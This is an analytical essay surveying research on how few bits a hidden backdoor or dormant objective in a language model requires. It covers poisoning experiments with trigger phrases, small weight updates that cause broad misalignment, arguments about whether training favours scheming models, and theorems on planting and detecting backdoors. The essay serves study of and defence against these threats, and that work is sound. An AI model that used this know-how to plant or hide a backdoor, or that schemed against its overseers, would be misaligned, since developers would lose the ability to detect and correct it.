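*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall. Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure institutions and the work of little-cited computer scientists. A model cannot work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. After removing ambiguous questions, Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation between models.

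The estimates for closed models are rough. Li puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than the count active per token, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Li also found that, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled hardly more facts than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. There is little sign that the number of bits per parameter in production models has been rising, whatever its true value.

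Li argues on theoretical grounds that storing a given number of facts requires a minimum number of parameters, because each parameter holds only 2 to 4 bits. This treats a measured density as an upper limit. A model that recalls 14 billion bits of facts needs at least 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each, but the counting bound, at 16 bits each, requires only 875 million. The size estimates rest on the calibration curve instead, so they hold as long as closed models store facts about as densely as open ones.

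The test also shows that questioning a model can miss much of the information it stores. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering. On Li's curve, that gap corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size, although the weights were identical. Li treats the size estimates for models that often decline to answer as lower limits. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6. Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8, not to a smaller model.

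Allen-Zhu and Li found a more extreme case in earlier work. A model trained on biographies that each appeared in only one fixed wording could recite them, but it could retrieve almost none of the facts when later trained to answer questions about them.

### Learned capacity and file size

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10^11 bits, or 45 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation from what much smaller models stored during training. A better training method might increase it, and Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter would reduce it to 25 gigabytes. The hard limit is the size of the model's file, which in bfloat16 is 1.6 × 10^12 bits, or 200 gigabytes.

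The difference matters most when somebody might interfere with the weights. A person who writes them directly does not depend on gradient descent, and could fill all 200 gigabytes with an archive if the file no longer had to work as a language model. Researchers have also hidden data in the low-order bits of working models' weights. The 45-gigabyte figure therefore does not limit how much such a person could store. An operator can lower the hard ceiling to 100 gigabytes by rounding the weights to 8 bits and running only the rounded copy. The model would lose almost no knowledge if Allen-Zhu and Li's result carries over to large models.

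The hard ceiling can support a claim that a model does not contain some very large body of data. Suppose that the 100-billion-parameter model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and that each token carries two bits that could not be predicted from general knowledge of language and the world. The corpus then contains 2 × 10^13 unpredictable bits, so the model can reproduce at most 8 percent of it word for word. With the learned capacity of 45 gigabytes, the share would be at most 1.8 percent. Even 1.8 percent of the corpus is 180 billion tokens, enough for more than a million novels, so neither figure rules out that the model stores one person's medical records.

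The learned figure helps forecast how much ordinary training is likely to store when nobody is trying to hide anything. It can help a developer judge whether a dataset is small enough for a model to memorize in full, or whether membership inference is likely to work. Because the measurements are lower limits, they can also establish that a risk exists. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with 40 million parameters of its own, can hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. A hospital that fine-tunes an adapter on patient notes therefore cannot assume that the file is too small to leak them. To guarantee an upper limit on leakage, it would have to use the full size of the file, which is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

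The choice between the two figures makes little difference for a dormant objective, because an 800-bit rule would take up a negligible share of either.

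## How few bits a dormant objective needs

The number of bits a dormant objective needs depends on what the model already contains. The condition that activates it could be an arbitrary list of inputs, a short rule for identifying those inputs, or a pointer to a concept the model learned for other reasons. A pointer can take hundreds of times fewer bits than a list.

### Lists, rules and pointers

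Suppose a model can receive n different inputs and departs from its normal behaviour on exactly k of them. The number of possible sets of exceptions is the binomial coefficient (n choose k), so a code that can describe any of them needs log2 (n choose k) bits. For 1,000 exceptions among a billion inputs, naming one input takes log2 10^9, or 29.9 bits, so naming all 1,000 in order takes 29,897 bits. Their order does not matter, and there are 1,000! possible orders, so the description can be shorter by log2 1,000!, or 8,529 bits, which leaves about 21,400 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that models have stored in training experiments, that description would fill about 6,000 parameters.

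If the model may also misbehave on inputs outside the list, up to a million of the billion in total, the requirement falls to about 10,000 bits, because one description works for every list that fits inside the same million. But a tester who tries inputs at random will then hit an exception about once in a thousand attempts, instead of once in a million.

The list records only where the model departs from normal behaviour. If each exception also has its own unpredictable 100-bit response, the responses add another 100,000 bits.

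The number of bits needed to store a rule does not depend on how many inputs the rule covers. If a model can already recognize dates, the rule "every text dated after a certain day" needs only about 15 bits to specify one day in a century. The same is true of a rule that looks for a secret key. A random 256-bit key takes up the storage capacity of about 71 parameters, whether it appears in one input or a trillion.

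The network also needs a circuit to check the key. A single linear threshold unit with 256 weights of +1 or −1 can do this if the digits arrive in fixed positions and are coded as +1 or −1. The weighted sum reaches 256 only when every digit matches, and one wrong digit lowers it to 254. Finding the key inside ordinary text takes additional circuitry. Each extra digit still adds only one bit of storage and halves the chance that a random string matches the key.

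A pointer to a concept the model already recognizes takes even fewer bits. If the model can recognize ten million concepts, specifying one takes about 23 bits, which fewer than seven parameters can store. A rule of the form "when A is present, pursue B" needs two such pointers, or about 47 bits, plus whatever is needed to connect them to the model's behaviour.

Ordinary prompting suggests that short descriptions like these can be enough. If a 100-character instruction makes a model adopt a different goal, then at most 800 bits describe that change in behaviour, given the model. The weights would also need a way to produce the effect without the prompt, which could take more or fewer bits. Experiments with very small weight updates measure the number of bits needed more directly.

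### A useful update of 208 bits

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that would make a language model better at mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a model of this size has millions of trainable parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of small random matrices in advance and trains only the coefficients that control how much of each matrix is mixed into the model's weights. Many layers can share the same coefficients, so the number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

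Training 13 coefficients with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-style word problems, from 76 to 91 percent. At 16 bits each, those coefficients take up 208 bits (26 bytes). Training 120 coefficients raised accuracy to 95 percent, and training just one raised it by about 4 points.

The 208 bits (26 bytes) are an upper limit on the description length of the new behaviour, given the original model and the random matrices. Anyone who has those can rebuild the improved model from these bits. The random matrices contain no information about the task, because the researchers fixed them before training.

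The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Another comparison in the paper uses an earlier study's GSM8K score of 88.2 percent for the untrained model. The gain is clearer on the harder tests. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 coefficients raised the score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for training all 7.6 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 coefficients and 84 percent with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training pushes the model to learn every detail of the example solutions, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning provides at most one bit per attempt, indicating whether it succeeded. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each provide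 at most 90,000 bits of feedback, and the model needed to retain no more than 208 bits.

An update this small is very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the knowledge was already there and the update only had to change the model's style, for instance towards longer worked solutions. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also needed fewer coefficients to get within 5 percent of their best performance. If this holds more generally, redirecting a larger model takes fewer bits, even though more are available.

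Llama models, however, needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. All the experiments were on mathematics. The improvement was also unconditional, so making it appear only after a trigger would take additional bits to encode the trigger.

### Small updates that cause broad misalignment

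For harmful behaviour, the closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Nadaf describes the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

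Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix, so it has one parameter for each of the matrix's rows and columns. For a square matrix of this model's width, 5,120, that is 10,240 parameters, or about 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. This is again only an upper limit, and since the training was supervised, a much smaller update might have the same effect.

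The misalignment was sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as the length of the answers. Training on forty examples of good financial advice seemed to remove it, and even to protect the model against a second round of training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

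Nadaf's own experiments bear on whether this kind of training builds a new disposition or points to an existing one. The same 14-billion-parameter model processed identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because only the prompts differed, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarized these differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

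After normal fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, none were. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

The removal experiment is weaker evidence because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. The addition experiment avoids that problem and suggests the model already contained most of what broad misalignment required. Both experiments used the same model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they do not show where the subspace came from.

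*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also produced broad misalignment by adding a vector derived from a narrow task to a model's activations. The effect appeared across several model families and sizes, though its severity varied widely. There may be no single direction that works in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

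### The number of poisoned documents

An attacker who cannot change the weights directly may still be able to plant a backdoor by adding documents to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but no model learned this with 100.

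The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor measures how much evidence training requires, not how much storage the backdoor takes up. The random tokens in 250 of these documents contain roughly 3 million bits, but the model only has to learn the trigger phrase and the rule that gibberish follows it, which a programmer could state in a few hundred bits. The rule is equally short whether the model has 600 million parameters or 13 billion. If the required evidence depends mainly on the rule, one might expect the number of documents to stay nearly constant across these sizes, as it does. However, description length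 alone does not predict how fast gradient descent will learn the rule.

In two other settings, Souly and colleagues again found that a backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

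These behaviours are simple, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. It became common with about 1,000 or more. The number of examples again mattered more than their share, but because all the runs used one model, they don't test whether the number needed stays constant as models grow.

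Clean data can supply part of a backdoor's specification. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a set of poisoned examples that produced no backdoor alone could produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learned from the clean examples which feature of the poisoned ones was the trigger. Harmless data also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger in the *SilentCall* experiments. When there were at least as many harmless examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor misfired on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger.

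*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of models that later learned to write shell commands. The finished models never produced the planted output on the ordinary prompts of a shell-command benchmark.

### Simplicity arguments for scheming

A model might also acquire a dormant objective without anyone planting it. The literature calls a model a schemer if it behaves well in training to advance a long-term goal that its developers did not intend. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training may favour schemers because their goals take fewer bits to specify.

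Hubinger treats a model as made up of a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. Any model that does well on sufficiently varied and difficult tasks needs much the same world model and procedure, so the difference in description length comes from the objective. An aligned model must contain either a full statement of what its developers want or a pointer that identifies it correctly in every training situation. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because it can work out from its world model that pleasing the developers will get it more coins later. If the developers' aims are more complicated, only the aligned model's objective gets longer.

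The argument can also be made by counting goals. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while few goals count as aligned, so training has to fix fewer bits to produce a schemer than to produce an aligned model.

One disadvantage of schemers is that they need extra computation to reason from their goal to the behaviour the developers want. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent schemers from arising, because training that strongly favoured fast algorithms would also produce models that generalize badly.

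Hubinger says a gap of 10 bits between an aligned model and a schemer might be easy to overcome, while a gap of 10,000 could require a fundamental change in how developers train models. He does not estimate the actual size of the gap.

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, tries to bound how many fewer parameters a schemer's goal could need than an honest model's. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 percent of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average. Even if the simplest scheming goal took only one parameter, a schemer that did not have to represent honesty in its goal would need at most 999,999 fewer parameters than a model that did.

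Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to imitate it. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. A 50-bit pointer can identify any of them, so at one parameter per bit the aligned goal needs at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest scheming goal, or one part in 20 billion of the model. With fewer concepts, the pointer would be shorter.

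Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. The reasoning involved in scheming could also take up parameters, which would reduce or reverse the advantage. He is also wary of the argument's other assumptions. If training searched for the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it took, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, which he finds hard to believe.

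### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same style of reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary training. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 sums, so a complete table of answers takes about 179 megabytes to specify. Nearly all the tables that agree with the 992 training problems are wrong almost everywhere else. If training picked among them at random, the network would fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalize.

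Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, even though they are often close in parameter space to the ones it does produce. A lack of capacity does not explain their absence, since the experiments show that they exist. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no guide to how likely training is to produce one.

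They also reject the idea that a model stores its goal in a separate slot. On their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, and training shapes the behaviour directly. They add that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

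Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope, defended counting as a starting point for someone who knows little about what training favours. If a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, and Bob ate out on Saturday, it is reasonable to give substantial weight to his having eaten at a Chinese one. Learning that Bob played golf last week, although the city has more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that much. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if overfitting and scheming share some feature that training disfavours. The obvious candidate is complexity, so the argument again depends on whether schemers are simpler than other models. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what training favours would outweigh an argument from counting.

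Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, most of which are huge tables. If we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 40-bit program comes up with probability 2^−40, whatever bits follow it, so short programs dominate. Addition has a shorter program than a table of random answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize.

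A prior that halves a goal's probability for each extra bit can still favour schemers. Suppose the aligned goal takes 40 bits, while a scheming goal takes 30 bits to specify "pursue some long-term goal" and 20 more to specify which one. Each particular scheming goal then takes 50 bits and is 1,024 times less likely than the aligned goal. But there are 2^20 of them, about a million, so together they are 1,024 times more likely. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the 30-bit part is shorter than the aligned goal, which Hubinger acknowledged one could dispute.

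Belrose answered that giving more weight to short programs is a substantive assumption about what is likely, not a neutral way of counting, and that there is no reason to expect results about idealized computers to apply to neural networks. Hubinger also pointed to experiments with planted backdoors, in which large models' deceptive reasoning survived further training. When pressed on how a planted backdoor differs from a goal that arises naturally, Hubinger agreed that the evidence was not conclusive.

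Hubinger's reply answers the addition example, but it doesn't establish whether gradient descent weights goals by length. Nobody has measured the lengths compared in the argument.

The effect of a small difference in bits also depends on how training favours simplicity. If it does so mainly because a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, 50 bits are negligible, which is enough to support Carlsmith's conclusion. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training selects a model, a 50-bit difference between two models means odds of about 10^15 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. A difference too small to affect whether an objective fits in a model can therefore still determine whether training produces it.

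### Hidden content that size can exclude

A capacity bound depends only on storage, and none of these estimates comes close to filling a large model. Even Carlsmith's million parameters would take up only 2 megabytes at 16 bits each, less than a millionth of V4-Pro's file. To rule out an 800-bit rule by accounting for the model's storage, an auditor would have to measure the space used by everything else to within 800 bits. Measurements of how much models learn range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which for V4-Pro leaves an uncertainty of about 3 trillion bits, enough for 4 billion such rules.

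A model filled to capacity would be no safer than one with spare capacity, because it could make room for a rule made of two pointers by forgetting the 47.6 bits of facts about one fictional person in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset.

A model's size can rule out content that is both large and incompressible. An arbitrary table with a yes or no for every 45-bit input takes 2^45 bits, or 35 trillion, more than the 25.6 trillion in V4-Pro's file at 16 bits per parameter. A table for 44-bit inputs would fit, but it would take up 69 percent of the file, leaving much less for the model's visible abilities.

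A second, unrelated model of similar size is hard to rule out. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 8 removes almost none of a model's knowledge, so a 16-bit file has enough bits for two such models with the same number of parameters. To rule out a second model, the auditor needs a smaller file and a lower bound on how many bits the visible model uses. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model runs at 8 bits per parameter, or 800 billion bits in total, and tests show that it can recall 200 billion bits of unpredictable facts. At most 600 billion bits remain for anything unrelated to those facts, so a hidden model that needed 700 billion bits of its own would not fit.

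The argument fails if the hidden model can use the visible one's knowledge. The hidden model then needs only enough bits to describe how the two differ. In the GSM8K experiment, 208 bits described the difference between the original model and the improved one.

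## How spare capacity opens a model to backdoors and limits their detection

A model's file size cannot rule out a short dormant rule, so two theories of backdoors instead use measures that depend on the kind of function the model computes. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure how much freedom a class of classifiers has left after it classifies every ordinary input correctly. They prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data if and only if some of this freedom remains. Christiano and colleagues use the VC dimension of the class to bound how well a defender can recognize a trigger as it arrives.

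### Excess memorization capacity

In Manoj and Blum's example, a spammer takes typical spam emails, adds an unnoticeable mark such as a special character, labels them "not spam" and inserts them into a filter's training data. The mark must not change an email's true label, so marked spam is still spam. The learner then picks any classifier in its class that makes no errors on the combined data. The attack succeeds if the filter works normally on ordinary email but lets through nearly all marked spam.

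Let H be the class of classifiers, D the distribution of ordinary inputs and h* the correct classifier. The class can memorize k sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k on top of h* if the sets do not overlap and, for each of the 2^k ways of assigning them answers b₁, …, b_k, H contains a classifier ĥ such that

- ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D.

The excess memorization capacity is the largest such k. Ordinary inputs fall in these sets with probability zero, because both answers must be available for each set, so Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant. The capacity is at most the VC dimension, because picking one input from each set gives k inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

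A poisoning attack exists if the model class can memorize at least one set of inputs that the attacker can produce with a permitted mark, such as all the emails that result from marking ordinary spam. The attacker needs on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where ε is the share of marked inputs that may fail to fool the model and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. If the class can memorize k such sets, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

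The number of poisoned examples does not depend on the amount of clean data, so their share of the data can be arbitrarily small. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models, except that the theorem's number grows with the VC dimension, while the number in the experiments stayed nearly constant as models grew. The theorem gives a number that always works, but a particular attack may need far fewer.

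If the capacity is zero on the sets the attacker can reach, no attack of this kind succeeds. When some ordinary inputs look like marked spam, a filter that gets marked spam wrong also makes errors on ordinary email, and enough clean data will prevent that. When none do, the backdoored filter and the correct one agree on all ordinary email but give opposite answers on marked spam. The class has then memorized an irrelevant set, which contradicts the assumption that its capacity is zero.

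### Unused directions

Spare capacity is easiest to find in linear classifiers. For example, a spam filter might use three features, the third of which is zero in all ordinary email. The correct rule is "spam if x₁ + x₂ is positive", and this sum always lies between −10 and 10. The rule "spam if x₁ + x₂ − 20x₃ is positive" gives the same answers on all ordinary email. But if a spammer marks an email by setting x₃ to 1, the score is at most 10 − 20 = −10, so every marked email gets through. Changing −20 to +20 would make the filter block every marked email. Since a marked email can be given either label without changing the answers on ordinary email, the excess memorization capacity is at least 1.

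Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s if ordinary data vary in only s dimensions. A classifier with 10,000 features and data in 1,000 dimensions could therefore hold at least 9,000 separate backdoors. If d is large enough compared with s, the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction lies mostly outside the data and works with high probability.

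For linear classifiers, the theorem requires at least about d poisoned examples. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one can be enough for both kinds of model. The attacker must know some general facts, such as the size of the training set and the range of the data, but does not need to know any individual examples. If clean data do not vary in the poisoned direction, the poisoned linear model behaves identically to the clean one on ordinary inputs, so no test on such inputs could reveal the backdoor. The poisoned example might be easy to spot, because its required size in their theorem for linear classifiers can grow in proportion to the amount of training data. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a data filter would catch it.

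Capacity determines whether an attack is possible, but not how conspicuous the trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. For a linear model, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. For a neuron that can also learn one quadratic feature, it scales as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The neuron needs a smaller increase because it can align its feature with the trigger, while a linear model registers the trigger only as a shift in the average of the poisoned data. The theory assumes Gaussian data and an idealized form of feature learning, but networks trained on three small image datasets showed the same advantage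 for the attacker.

### Problems with no spare capacity

Some natural problems have no excess memorization capacity. Manoj and Blum give the example of a linear classifier whose ordinary data fill a convex region, so that every small ball inside it has positive probability. Changing the answer for any input in the region requires moving the boundary, which also misclassifies some of the ordinary data. With 1,000 features, such a classifier has a VC dimension of 1,000 but an excess memorization capacity of zero.

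Data that cover every possible input do not always have this effect. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct rule switches from no to yes once, and the class allows up to 11 switches. Changing the answer at one isolated point takes two switches, so the class can use the ten remaining switches to memorize five points, each with probability zero.

The definition treats an event of probability zero very differently from a rare one. A computer can receive only finitely many inputs of a given length. If each has some positive probability, however small, there are no irrelevant sets and the excess capacity is zero. An attacker who accepts errors on one ordinary input in a trillion may still succeed, because the impossibility theorem rules out only attacks that work no matter how much clean data the learner has.

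A learner who knows something about the problem can sometimes expose poisoning even when some directions are unused. The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest data point. Suppose clean data allow a margin of γ and a permitted mark moves an input by at most γ. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every yes example a score of at least 1 and every no example a score of at most −1. Such a vector exists for the clean data.

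With enough clean and poisoned examples, no weight vector within the length limit of 1/γ fits them all. Fitting them all would require the score to rise from at most −1 on some original input to at least 1 on its marked version. The two inputs are at most γ apart, so a rise of 2 takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. The poisoning therefore shows up as training error that the learner cannot remove. The number of examples needed depends on the margin and the size of the inputs but not on the number of features. With fewer poisoned examples, the theorem does not guarantee any error.

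Manoj and Blum extend this idea to other classifiers through adversarial training, in which the learner tries to answer correctly under every permitted mark. With enough data, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or finds an error high enough to reject the dataset. In their trials on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poisoned images. However, the learner has to know which marks to defend against. The proof also relies on VC bounds, and Manoj and Blum acknowledge that these do not explain why deep networks generalize.

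### A game of run-time detection

Christiano and colleagues consider an attacker who can rewrite the model directly instead of going through its training data. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
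4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full and draw more random inputs, and must then say which case it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender judges a particular input at run time. Christiano and colleagues chose run-time detection because it can be computationally infeasible to tell from the weights alone whether a model has a backdoor.

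They show that the order of the first two steps is essential, using the class of functions that return yes on exactly one input. Suppose inputs are random 40-bit strings and the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f. The attacker can let f return yes only on the trigger and f* return yes only on some other random string, which in effect removes an old backdoor instead of adding a new one. Whether the defender gets f or f*, the function returns yes on one random string, and the input that comes with it is random and unrelated to that string. No method can therefore do better than a coin toss, even though the VC dimension is 1 and the functions differ on only two of the 2^40 inputs.

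If the attacker has to choose f first, the defender almost always wins. A random trigger is very unlikely to be the one input on which f returns yes, so f* has to return yes on the trigger, and therefore on no other input. The defender can flag any input that gets a yes, which raises a false alarm on one ordinary input in 2^40.

### Learning and voting

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension d, a defender with unlimited computing power has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. No method can guarantee more than 1 − (d−1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger, and a defender can always get one half by guessing. The best possible confidence therefore falls in proportion to dε, up to a constant factor, until it reaches one half.

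In the winning method, the defender predicts the original function's output on the given input and raises the alarm if the function in hand gives a different output. To make the prediction, the defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the function in hand and applies a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. The learning method's chance of error on a new input is at most d/m.

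The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it will probably miss the backdoor. If it includes an input on which f and f* disagree, the labels can mislead the learner. The probability of including such an input is at most (m − 1)ε, so the defender sets m just above 1/(5ε) to keep it to at most one in five. The defender then repeats the procedure r times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The probability that a quarter or more of the samples include such an input is at most e^(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as desired by increasing r.

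Voting cannot remove the learning method's own errors, since the method may be wrong about the same input every time. These errors cause a false alarm with probability at most 2d/m and a missed trigger with probability at most 4d/m. The average of these two bounds is 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

To prove the opposite limit, Christiano and colleagues let the attacker use d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input gets most of the probability, and the other d − 1 get ε each and random labels. With probability (d−1)ε, the trigger is one of those d − 1 inputs, and the attacker flips its label and changes nothing else. The altered labels are just as random as the originals, so the defender can only guess and is wrong half the time.

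With d = 10^6 and ε = 10^−9, dε is 0.001. The best method wins at least 98.5 percent of games and at most about 99.95 percent. Each sample contains 200 million inputs, and the learner's error is at most 0.5 percent. With 2,000 votes, one per sample, contaminated samples spoil the result less than once in 20,000 games. This requires 400 billion random inputs, which the function itself labels.

This confidence assumes that the defender faces a trigger half the time. Real triggers may be much rarer. In this case, the theorem allows false alarms on up to 1 percent of ordinary inputs, or 10 million in a billion, while the backdoor changes the answer on about one in a billion. The method would be practical only if false alarms caused little trouble.

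With d = 10^12 and the same ε, dε is 1,000, and no method can guarantee better than a coin toss. The attacker can spread the probability over 10^12 inputs with independent labels, so a sample of 200 million almost never contains any information about the trigger's label. To win 98.5 percent of games again, the defender would need the two functions to differ on no more than one input in 10^15. In general, the theorem shows that a defender can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss if ε is below 1/(30d), but not if ε is 1/(d−1) or more.

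The VC dimension cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights, so file size alone gives a guarantee of this kind. For a model with V4-Pro's 25.6 trillion bits, a defender with unlimited computing power can do better than chance if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 770 trillion. This calculation treats the model as a yes/no classifier and still requires a random trigger.

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organization. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε would be small for a dormant objective that arises in training, because training would remove an objective that often changed the model's behaviour. If the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters and the amount of training data grows in proportion, the objectives that survive have ε well below 1/d.

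The constants in the theorem leave some doubt about this argument. Suppose d is 10^12 and developers train the model on 20 trillion inputs. A behaviour that appears about once in the whole run has an ε of 5 × 10^−14, so dε is 0.05. The guaranteed confidence is then 1 − 0.75, or 25 percent, which is worse than guessing. The upper limit on confidence is 97.5 percent, so the theorem leaves open whether a good defence exists. ARC notes that learning usually works better in practice than VC theory predicts, and that a defence based on learning would benefit from this.

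Christiano and colleagues also describe a method in which the defender draws one random function from the neighbourhood of the given one, instead of relearning the function thousands of times. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the given one. Because f and f* are so similar, their neighbourhoods are nearly the same, so the drawn function is about as likely to give the original answer on the trigger whether the defender was given f or f*. The chance of failure is larger than for voting by only a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, sampling weights close to the existing ones might be a practical approximation.

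### Limits on computation

The learning method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so the theorem does not provide a practical defence. For some classes, a faster learner can replace it. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find an accurate classifier from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues use the same voting procedure to prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

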